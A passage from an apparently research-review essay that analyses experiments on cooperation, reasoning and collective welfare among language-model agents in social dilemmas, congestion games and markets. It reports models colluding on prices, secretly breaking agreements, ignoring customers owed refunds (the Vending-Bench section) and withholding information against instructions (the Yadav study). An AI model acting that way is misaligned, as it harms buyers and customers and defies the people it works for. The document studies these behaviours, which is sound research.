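Repetition is the strongest answer to the objection, because it needs no contract, mediator or costly sanctions, and it reached an efficiency of 0.99 after selection. But it requires partners who recognise each other and expect to meet again. In an open market where partners keep changing, agents would have to rely on reputation, which reached only 0.23 to 0.32. Tewolde and colleagues also leave open whether any of these rules would withstand agents that a developer had trained specifically to exploit them.

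## Does reasoning itself cause the fall in cooperation?

New rules can make selfish models cooperate, but that doesn't explain why several reasoning models defected where similar models without reasoning had cooperated. If thinking itself lowers cooperation, the remedy is to have models think less, but if the training or the instructions are responsible, developers can change those and keep the reasoning.

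### Four explanations and their predictions

Reasoning may simply help agents find the choice that maximizes their own payoff. If so, it should lower cooperation only where cooperating reduces that payoff. It should not lower cooperation in a harmony game, where each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does, and it could raise cooperation in a long repeated game.

Alternatively, the training that teaches a model to reason may change its goals. Li and Shirado's suggestion about techniques borrowed from competitive games is one example. If so, the model should cooperate less even when it reasons only briefly, and it might withhold help even when helping wouldn't lower its own payoff. The effect should also differ between developers, since they train their models differently.

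The instructions could also be responsible. Li and Shirado never told the models whose points should count. A model can answer immediately without settling this, but one that looks for the best choice needs a definition of "best", which in game theory exercises is usually the highest payoff for the player. If so, stating a goal should remove most of the difference in cooperation. Even GPT-4o mostly stopped cooperating when Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its own points.

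Finally, weaker models may cooperate because they misread the game. If so, reasoning corrects a mistake, and weaker models should also make mistakes in other games, including some where they cooperate too little.

| Explanation | Thinking switched on in one model, one-off dilemma | Harmony game | Helping is free and the stated goal is the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reveals the selfish optimum | Less cooperation | Reasoners cooperate fully | Reasoners help |
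| Training changes the aim | Little change | Depends on the new aim | Some reasoners withhold help |
| The prompt leaves the goal open | Less cooperation, unless the prompt states a group goal | Reasoners cooperate fully | Reasoners help |
| Weaker models misread the game | Less cooperation | Weaker models make mistakes | Weaker models fail, stronger ones help |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. For example, a reasoning model may interpret the payoffs more accurately than its predecessor and also give more weight to its own share of them.

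### Three pairs in repeated games

The most direct test is to switch thinking on and off within one model. In Li and Shirado's one-off games, this greatly changed Qwen3-30B's behavior but barely affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Affonso's study of 25 models includes three further comparisons, in games of ten rounds. Two compare one model with and without thinking, and the third compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which were trained separately. The rates below are averages over ten games that the study classes as cooperation games, played against other models and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

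| Model | Cooperation overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |

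Thinking made almost no difference to Haiku's cooperation, lowered Gemini's slightly if at all, and was associated with more cooperation in the DeepSeek pair. Each figure is based on 283 to 587 games. Treating the games as independent gives 95% ranges for the change of about −5 to +4 points for Haiku, −5 to +1 for Gemini and +1 to +10 for DeepSeek. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider because the same partners and games recur, but the results still rule out a collapse like Qwen's in the one-off prisoner's dilemma.

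The extra thinking did raise the scores for strategic depth in all three pairs. These scores come from games such as the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A good player has to work out what others will guess, what they expect others to guess, and so on. The models therefore reasoned further about their opponents without cooperating much less, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deeper reasoning by itself makes a model defect.

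R1's higher cooperation rate came entirely from forgiving defection, not from better reciprocity. It responded to cooperation slightly less often than V3 did, and if it had forgiven as rarely as V3, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 31%, roughly V3's level. Forgiving this often can also give a partner a reason to defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and treating the rates in the table as fixed, a partner who always cooperates with R1 earns 3 × 0.507 = 1.52 points a round, while one who always defects earns 1 + 4 × 0.228 = 1.91. Against V3, they earn 1.64 and 1.35 respectively. The calculation is rough because the rates combine many games and partners, but it suggests that partners have a reason to cooperate with V3 but not with R1.

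Several differences in design could explain why R1 cooperated more than V3 here and less in Li and Shirado's experiment:

- Li and Shirado's games lasted one round, while Affonso's models saw the full history and could influence what their partners did next.
- V3 almost never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, which left R1 hardly any room to cooperate less. Only their public goods game showed a clear drop.
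- Affonso varied the option labels and their order at random, which Li and Shirado did not.
- One of Affonso's ten games is the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it is not too crowded. Staying at home there is not cooperation in the usual sense, so the overall rate does not measure behaviour in social dilemmas alone.

The length of the game probably matters most, but neither study varied only the length for this pair. Affonso's prompt also stated that there would be ten rounds, so a selfish player should have defected at least in the last one. R1's cooperation rate stayed flat to the end, so it was not acting on this calculation, which is the easiest one to get right.

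Affonso planned versions with different stated goals but did not run them at scale, so the study can't test whether an open goal causes the fall in cooperation. Its results give some support to the idea that training affects cooperation. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso lists Gemini 3 Flash as a model without thinking, but according to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, it uses a high level of thinking by default. It cooperated more than any other model outside Anthropic's range, which would be strange if thinking generally suppressed cooperation.

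### When cooperating is also the selfish choice

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects* compared three older models that don't reason at length (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer ones that do (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). It presented the games as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the partner followed a script.

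In their harmony game, both players earn 8 points if both choose green, 7 if only one does and 3 if both choose blue. Choosing green instead of blue earns a player 1 more point if the other chooses green and 4 more if the other chooses blue. The two players always earn the same amount, so selfish and generous players should both choose green, and a player who wants to beat the other gains nothing by choosing blue. Choosing blue therefore suggests that a player misunderstood the game rather than that it was selfish.

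The older models chose green only about 60% of the time. They mostly did so with generous partners and often switched to blue after their partner did. Claude 3.5 once justified choosing blue by saying it would earn at least 7 points, though it earns 3 if both players choose it. Every model had answered all the questions correctly in a quiz on the rules of the main game. The older models could state the rules of a game but didn't reliably apply them. The newer models chose green in every round under every condition.

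This is good evidence that weaker models misread games, but not that misreading makes them more cooperative. In the harmony game, their mistakes made them cooperate too little, because they copied their partners when they should have cooperated regardless. A model that copies its partner will look cooperative or selfish depending on the partner, and in a one-off game it has no earlier move to copy.

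The researchers also set the newer models to think as little as possible. With one run per condition, the only lapse was Claude's defection in the fifth round against a partner who had chosen blue four times. Most of the improvement over the older models therefore seems to come from what the newer ones learned in training, rather than from thinking at length about each move. Thinking was also not enough to ensure full cooperation, since six open-weight models, including two thinking versions, all fell short of it in the harmony game.

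In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, the newer models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds and the older ones in 43% to 57%. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous script and 18% with an extortionate one. The researchers also measured how much the partner's strategy explained a model's choices. On average this was higher for the reasoning models, but only because of the Gemini models, where it rose from 0.32 to 0.86. It hardly changed for Claude (0.96 and 0.95) and fell slightly for GPT (0.72 and 0.69).

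Refusing to cooperate with the extortioner probably did not maximize the models' own points. Extortion makes cooperating the more profitable reply, so a player who had worked out the script and cared only about points would have given in. The models believed they were playing a person, who might have learned from their resistance, so resisting was not foolish. But it looks more like reciprocity than a calculation of the best reply.

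The last round, where defecting always pays, is a cleaner test. The table adds up the choices of models facing a generous partner.

| Developer | Older model, cooperated in the last round | Newer reasoning model, cooperated in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 351 of 351 | 90 of 90 |
| Google | 257 of 351 (73%) | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| OpenAI | 252 of 351 (72%) | 0 of 90 |

All three newer models understood the harmony game perfectly, so they could recognise a move that is better whatever the other player does. Only OpenAI's model consistently chose such a move when it meant exploiting a cooperative partner. Reasoning may be necessary to find the move that maximises a player's own payoff, but whether a model chooses that move depends on something else, most likely its training. In the human data behind the study's design, people cooperated in 171 of 329 such last rounds (52%).

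The older and newer models in this comparison differ in much besides reasoning, and the newer ones had to explain every decision while the older ones mostly did not. The researchers say that isolating the cause would require switching thinking on and off in the same model, ideally testing several levels of thinking.

### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, defection can come from a selfish aim or from a correct reading of the payoffs, and it is hard to tell which. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the dilemma. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for 20 rounds at an imaginary company. Their tasks draw on 100 pieces of information, initially spread among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like at no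 cost, and they keep any piece they send. Only the agent that submits a task earns its $10,000, but the instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

The best policy is to request everything that is missing, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy finished 204.

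To tell whether the agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request, but the agents had to ask for what they needed. The agents submitted their own tasks in both versions. The table shows output as a percentage of the program's.

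| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

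OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when software answered the requests, so it could handle the rest of the job. When o3 had to answer them itself, output fell to about 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, came close to the maximum under the same conditions. General ability, measured by scores from a public ranking of chatbots, had no clear relationship with output, though a sample of eight models is large enough to detect only a strong relationship.

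The instructions stated the group's goal, so ambiguity about the goal can't explain o3's result. A simple calculation of self-interest can't explain it either, because withholding a piece doesn't raise the agent's own payoff. A selfish agent might withhold pieces in the hope of trading them, but it would first have to ignore the instructions. Three of OpenAI's reasoning models show the same pattern, while Google's and DeepSeek's don't, which again suggests that training is the cause.

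However, the test with automated requests may measure more than willingness to cooperate. Copies of o3-mini finished half of the possible tasks on their own but only 17% once software made their requests for them, an oddly large drop given that the requests had improved. They still answered 76.5% of requests, but the share of completed tasks that they submitted also fell, from 95.4% to 60.7%. Copies of o3 submitted only 43% of their completed tasks when requests were automated. Both models submitted every completed task when software answered the requests, so the many incoming messages may have distracted them from their own work.

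Small lapses also compound in this game because each task needs all four missing pieces. The copies of o3 answered about 62% of automated requests. If each missing piece had a single holder and the answers were independent, only 0.62⁴, or about 15%, of tasks would receive all four pieces at the first attempt. Output could therefore be as low as 15% even if o3 left only about 38% of requests unanswered.

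Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies without automating anything. A $1,000 bonus for each piece an agent sent nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions instead raised it to 63. GPT-5-mini improved more with the policy, which raised its output from 79 tasks to 157, than with the bonus, which raised it to 137. These results suggest that o3's choices depended partly on its own revenue despite the instructions, while GPT-5-mini mainly lacked guidance on how to cooperate. The bonus also drew attention to sending, so part of its effect on o3 may have come from reminding it to send pieces.

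### What a written reason can show

The agents in this experiment also wrote "private thoughts" in each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One copy of o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The game has no market or prices, but o3 used about 27 trading terms per thousand words, compared with fewer than 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

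These notes may justify the withholding after the fact rather than cause it. In the example reply that the agents received, the thoughts come after the list of actions, so an agent that follows the example has already written its move when it explains it. Any hidden reasoning before the reply is not part of this record. The notes reappear in later prompts, so an agent that mentions leverage once will keep reading about it. In a version that hid earlier thoughts, along with other agents' revenues and public messages, o3's output rose only from 34 to 42 tasks, a change within the variation between runs.

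The smaller o3-mini is the best evidence that talk of bargaining can't on its own establish why a model failed. In the runs that supplied the notes, o3 talked of bargaining constantly, and its copies finished 34 tasks on average. Copies of o3-mini finished even fewer, 27, but phrases about withholding or leverage appeared in only 0.1% of their thoughts.

Affonso's records have the same ambiguity. Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation for nine rounds and about defecting in the tenth, exactly when their behaviour changed. This would happen whether the reasoning produced the choice or only described it. Written reasons are more useful when a model states something checkable before it moves. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects*, the models rated how likely their partner was to cooperate next. Before the last round with a generous, friendly partner with a good reputation,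 GPT-5.2's average rating was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it then defected every time, so fear of exploitation can't have been the main reason.

The stronger test is to change the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. Li and Shirado did this only crudely with GPT-4o, because they varied the number of reasoning steps but not their content.

### Stronger models and shared resources

In some settings, more capable models cooperate better. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and must avoid exhausting it. All but the strongest models failed to sustain the resource. Agents did better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. In a 2025 replication by Curvo and colleagues, large models again managed the resource better than small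 ones.

These results fit the idea that weaker models misread games, but here the misreading makes them take too much. A fisher who empties the lake also loses their own later catches, so part of the restraint is simply foresight. The models originally tested in GovSim predate o1, so the result concerns general capability and provides little evidence about the effects of training for reasoning.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared-resource game in which the effect of foresight is easy to calculate. Four players start with a stock of 16 units, and in each round a player takes either one-eighth or one-quarter of the stock. If all four take the smaller share, each gets 2 units and the stock grows back completely, so each ends with 40 units after 20 rounds. If all four take the larger share in the first round, each gets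 4 units and the stock is permanently gone. A lone player who takes the larger share once gains 2 extra units immediately and, if everyone is restrained afterwards, loses only about 0.7 units over the following rounds while the stock recovers. A player who thinks ahead can therefore see both the danger of a collapse and the gain from taking the larger share once.

Willis and colleagues used this game, along with a public goods game and a collective-risk game, to study what models do when the instructions state an attitude. They asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the requests asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. With 512 strategies for each combination of model, game and attitude, they could run groups of up to 256 players without querying the models again. To compare the strategies,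 they calculated how often each cooperated across every possible history of a seven-round game with four players.

| Model | Public goods game, collective / selfish | Collective-risk game, collective / selfish | Shared resource, collective / selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

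The attitude changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by 60 percentage points in the public goods game, while thinking changed it by half a point in Affonso's games. The two studies measure cooperation differently, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that, at least for this model, the goal matters far more than the amount of thinking. The lack of a stated goal in Li and Shirado's prompts therefore looks like a serious gap.

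Stating a collective goal did not make the strategies good at achieving it. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the players contribute, and each player who does not contribute keeps 1 point. A group of four earns 10 points if exactly two contribute, but only 8 if all four do. GPT-5.4 Mini's collective strategies contributed 91% of the time. Better reasoning could therefore lower cooperation in this game while raising the group's total score.

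Users may also come to choose selfish goals. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. In groups of four, the population ended with 65% of the possible range of welfare in the public goods game, 57% in the collective-risk game and 91% in the shared-resource game. In groups of 64, the figures were 4%, 23% and 15%, and at least 80% of users had selfish strategies.

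Group size matters partly because it changes how much of a contribution returns to the player who makes it. In the public goods game, the multiplier is 2, so a player who gives 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users have collective strategies, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users and do well enough to be copied, but a group of 64 will practically never consist entirely of them.

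All the strategies came from models at a low reasoning setting, and the study does not compare older with newer models, so it can't show whether reasoning speeds up or slows this decline. It does show that a population can become selfish through users' choices without any change in the models.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

Each existing study holds some of the relevant conditions fixed. Affonso varied thinking within two models and stated the horizon, but did not compare different goals. Tewolde and colleagues stated a selfish goal and tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, but the recent models they tested defected in the one-off games either way. Yadav and colleagues stated a group goal but did not vary thinking.

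A cleaner experiment would vary how much a single model thinks before answering, from none to several larger amounts. At each level of thinking, the model would receive the same rules, with the option labels in random order, and the same statement about the length of the game. The researchers would repeat the comparison with three goals (none stated, the player's own points, and the group's total) and three lengths (one round, exactly ten rounds, and a continuation probability of 0.8). They would also use a harmony game to check whether the model understands the payoffs at each level of thinking. Some partners would follow fixed scripts, so that a change in the model's behaviour doesn't alter the partner it faces.

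The explanations predict different patterns:

- If thinking reveals the selfish optimum, it should lower cooperation in the one-off game when the goal is the player's own points. It should not do so when the goal is the group's total, and with a continuation probability of 0.8 it should make cooperation more conditional on what the partner does.
- If the open goal is the problem, thinking should matter mainly when the prompt states no goal, and behaviour there should approach that of a model told to maximise its own points.
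- If misreading makes the model cooperate, the version without thinking should also make mistakes in the harmony game, and its cooperation in the dilemma should fall as those mistakes disappear.

Switching a model's thinking on and off can't reveal whether training changed its aims, because the model has had the same training in both settings. Detecting such a change requires comparing the model before and after its reasoning training, with both versions answering without thinking first. Usually only the developer can do this, unless both versions are public.

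Two further controls would help. In one group of trials, the researchers could ask the model to write the same amount about an unrelated subject, to separate the effect of reasoning about the game from that of producing more text. In another, they could insert reasoning that ends in the opposite recommendation and see whether the model follows it.

The experiment would need many games to detect a small effect. Haiku's cooperation rate varied by about 39 percentage points from game to game in Affonso's data, so detecting a 5-point change with 80% probability would take about 950 independent games at each setting. A 10-point change would take about 240. An effect as large as the one Li and Shirado found in Qwen would be obvious after a few games.

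## Does more cooperation mean more collective welfare?

Even an experiment that isolated the effect of thinking would measure only how often models cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma and the basic public goods game, that rate is nearly enough to measure collective welfare, because every cooperative act adds to the group's total payoff. It is not enough when a group needs its members to act differently, or when the players gain at the expense of people outside the game. Maintaining cooperation can also reduce payoffs by more than cooperation raises them.

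### A resource that only some can use

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies a congestion game. In each round, seven agents decide separately whether to try to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging stations. The resource can serve C agents, where C is between 1 and 6, and it overloads if more than C try to use it. Generosity alone is not enough in this game, because some agents have to hold back, but the resource stands idle if all of them do.

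Each agent contains a small language model that reads how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Code outside the model adds up the probabilities it gives to the numbers from 0 to C. The result, f, is the model's forecast of the chance that demand will fit. Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and tries to use the resource with probability

p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

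An agent with p = 1 follows its forecast. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite, so if it forecasts only a 20% chance that demand will fit, it tries 80% of the time. At p = 0.5 the forecast has no effect, and the agent tries half the time.

Johnson compared five levels of what he calls sophistication:

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each tries independently with probability C/7 |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions change with experience |
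| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models whose dispositions change with experience |
| 5 | As in level 4, with an added rule that groups agents with similar dispositions |

When the capacity was less than about half the number of agents, level 1 overloaded the resource least and level 2 most. When the capacity was clearly more than half, levels 4 and 5 hardly ever overloaded the resource. The crossover stayed near one-half in groups of 11 and 15 agents.

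Johnson's explanation is that agents stop choosing independently. At level 5 they usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. The effect is easy to calculate if we assume that agents in the same group always act alike, that exactly one group tries in each round, and that the seventh agent tries half the time. The table compares the resulting overload rates with those of seven independent agents and of seven agents that all follow a single coin toss. In both comparison cases, each agent tries with probability C/7.

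| Capacity | Seven independent agents | All seven act as one | Two opposing groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 14% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 29% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 43% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 71% | 0% |
| 6 | 34% | 86% | 0% |

Independent agents and agents that act as one create the same average demand, C, but acting as one makes the variance seven times as large. Demand is then either 0 or 7, and 7 always exceeds capacity. This group's low figures at capacities of 1 and 2 don't indicate success, because the resource is always either idle or overloaded, so nobody ever uses it successfully. Opposing groups keep demand at 3 or 4, which exceeds a capacity of 2 but not a capacity of 4. This is why the crossover comes where it does.

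### Whether the agents became more intelligent

No step between Johnson's levels makes an agent better at reasoning. The agents use GPT-2 and other models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which continue a string of digits without information about the rules, the capacity or the group size. Level 3 adds variety among the models, and level 5 adds a grouping rule that Johnson wrote himself. Level 1 starts with the access probability C/7, which only someone who knows the capacity and the group size can set. Level 1's success under scarcity may therefore show the value of a well-informed designer rather than of simple agents.

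Some of the overload also follows from the formula. When capacity is very low, a sensible forecast is that demand will exceed it. Agents that follow the forecast stay away, while agents with dispositions near 0 go because the formula makes them act against the forecast.

The group's total score is a poor measure of how well it used the resource. If demand fits, agents that tried to use the resource gain a point and those that held back lose one. If the resource overloads, the points are reversed. With a capacity of 1, a round in which exactly one agent tries uses the resource perfectly but gives the group 1 − 6 = −5 points, while a round in which two agents try and overload it gives the group 5 − 2 = 3. Learning from these points therefore does not push agents towards avoiding overload. Johnson reports that at this capacity the agents that followed their forecasts at level 5 won 84.2% of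 the time, while the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, so nearly all those wins must have come from holding back.

Johnson argues that small models are realistic for cars or medical monitors that work without a reliable connection. For larger models, he relies on *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), by Mori and Johnson, in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same kind of game and the more capable models did worse. This result is closer to the claim in Johnson's title, but three models from three developers differ in too many ways to identify capability as the cause.

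*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) compared what groups of models earned with what they would earn at a Nash equilibrium, and found that larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. In congestion games for larger groups, all eight open-weight models did worse than the equilibrium. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games, but the researchers left them out of the group games because of the cost. The paper therefore lacks the results that would be most informative about capable agents in large groups.

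### Nine agents and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested recent models that could read and reason about their situation. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline, and in each round they could send it to server A, send it to server B, or wait. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could process six, but the status report was two rounds late, so it still listed server A as unavailable after the recovery.

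Agents rarely discovered the recovery on their own. In one test, code first sent every agent to server B, so none had tried server A. When the instructions didn't mention that server A could recover, agents chose it in none of 1,152 decisions. With a 69-word description of how a recovery could happen, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose server A in 99% of decisions when it received a detailed status report with a separate observation time for each server. That fell to about 1% with a compact report that had one time for both servers.

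The final round gives the clearest result. Nine jobs are left, and all nine agents learn that server A has just processed a job. If m agents choose server A and b choose server B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Sending seven jobs to server A and two to server B completes eight, the maximum. Sending all nine to server A completes six. Four of the five models tested (Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) sent nearly everything to server A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent about two-thirds of its jobs to server B and completed 4.9.

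Selfishness doesn't explain this loss. If the other eight agents choose server A, an agent that joins them has a 6/9 chance of finishing its job, but it is certain to finish on server B. A selfish agent that foresaw the crowd would have chosen server B, which would also have helped the group. The agents weren't told that only nine were left, but when Ezaki and colleagues told Haiku, it still chose server A every time.

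The nine agents in a group are copies of one model with identical prompts, so each has the same probability of choosing a given server. In a prisoner's dilemma, copies that reach the same conclusion can do very well because both may cooperate. Here, agents that reach the same conclusion all choose the same server. If each agent independently chose server A with the best possible probability, about 74%, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average. No model reached this benchmark, which resembles the access probability that Johnson assigned to his simplest agents.

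Ezaki and colleagues then added an unexplained number between 0 and 1 to each prompt. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others they got different ones. Across all groups, each number appeared equally often in both conditions.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
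| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent almost the same share of requests to server A with shared numbers (160 of 216) as with different ones (158 of 216). Only the mixture within each group changed, so a count of individual choices would not have shown any of the improvement. In a related test, copies of Sol never chose server B when their number was below 0.7 but usually did when it was higher, so different numbers gave the copies different roles.

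Sol and Opus crowded server A even though they reasoned at a medium setting, so reasoning did not remove the problem. The study did not, however, vary the amount of reasoning within a model. Crowding was harmless when there was enough capacity or time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round to go, Haiku's agents all chose server A and lost nothing. However, when server A could process only three jobs, telling Luna's agents that it had recovered reduced the number of completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75.

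### When sellers cooperate

In a market, the players' gain can come at the expense of people who are not playing. Suppose three sellers buy bottles of a drink for $1.50 each, and 200 people a day might want one. The most each person would pay varies evenly from $1.50 to $3.50, so each extra cent on the price loses one buyer. Everyone buys from the cheapest seller. A buyer gains the difference between the most they would have paid and the price.

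| Price | Bottles sold | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | 180 | $36.00 | $162.00 | $198.00 |
| $2.14 | 136 | $87.04 | $92.48 | $179.52 |
| $2.15 | 135 | $87.75 | $91.13 | $178.88 |

If competition has brought the price down to $1.70 and the sellers then agree to charge $2.15, their profit more than doubles. Buyers lose about $71, of which $52 goes to the sellers. The other $19 goes to no one, because 45 people who would have paid more than a bottle costs to supply no longer buy one.

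For the sellers, this is a social dilemma. Each earns $29.25 by sharing the market at $2.15, but a seller who drops to $2.14 takes every buyer and earns $87.04. Keeping the agreement improves collective welfare if only the players count, but reduces it if buyers are included.

Sellers that learn by trial and error can reach such outcomes without any agreement. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations of sellers that set prices by Q-learning, each remembering the last round's prices and learning only from its own profit. The sellers could not communicate and were not designed to collude. Even so, their profits typically rose 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices returned to their earlier level over the next few rounds. The same kind of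 threat sustains cooperation in the folk theorem, and the sellers' share of the possible gain is equivalent to efficiency. An efficiency of 0.8 would be a good result in a public goods game, but here it measures how far buyers have lost the benefit of competition. However, the sellers took a very large number of rounds to learn, and real sellers might not have that many.

Language models need no such training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level by themselves, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), which studied a market where firms choose how much to produce, also warns that its results depend on the prompt and the exact models. Communication may make collusion easier still.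 According to *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about eight-round auctions, every model tested used the message channel to negotiate and enforce price floors, although no prompt had suggested it. The auctions included no scripted bidders for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the agreements changed prices.

### Broken price agreements in a simulated street

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models compete. The company's posts show no steady trend towards or away from collusion. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models, and describes it as better aligned and worse at making money. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*,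 Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion, and in the company's other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In the July 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026).

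By the usual count, Sol defected on two cooperators, but buyers benefit much only if the broken promise sets off further price cuts. With the invented demand in the table above, a one-cent cut saves buyers about $1.35 a day in total, compared with the $71 that the price floor cost them. Further cuts seem to have followed a broken promise at least once. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised the TechCrunch report, says that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 without telling it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi.

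Other broken promises and hard bargaining did not help buyers. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times, Sol twice and Kimi once. Opus 5 also went into wholesale and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, which would have replaced a cartel of equals with one that it controlled. It ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. Vending Times gives Opus 5 the highest average final balance, $11,182, but a seller's balance doesn't show whether it sold more drinks or charged more for them. These accounts don't compare prices and sales with a run in which the models could not email each other, which would be needed to tell whether defection helped buyers.

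### What cooperation costs to maintain

Cooperation can also leave the players themselves worse off. In the disaster game that Huynh and colleagues used, a group that reaches the target exactly keeps 120 of its 240 units. If nobody contributes, the group expects to keep only 24 units at a 90% risk of disaster, so contributing is better. At a 10% risk, it expects to keep 216 units without contributing, so meeting the target lowers its expected holdings by 96 units, or 44%. Most of the models contributed about the same at both levels of risk, so a score based only on contributions would have been equally high in both cases.

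Punishment can use up more than contributions add, as it did in the group of o3-mini copies at the high setting. Huynh and colleagues point to formal work showing that the policy that maximises cooperation need not maximise welfare. In one such analysis, from 2024, The Anh Han, Manh Hong Duong and Matjaž Perc modelled populations in which players or an institution pay for incentives to cooperate. When they subtracted these costs from the population's total payoff, the best policy for welfare often differed from the best policy for cooperation.

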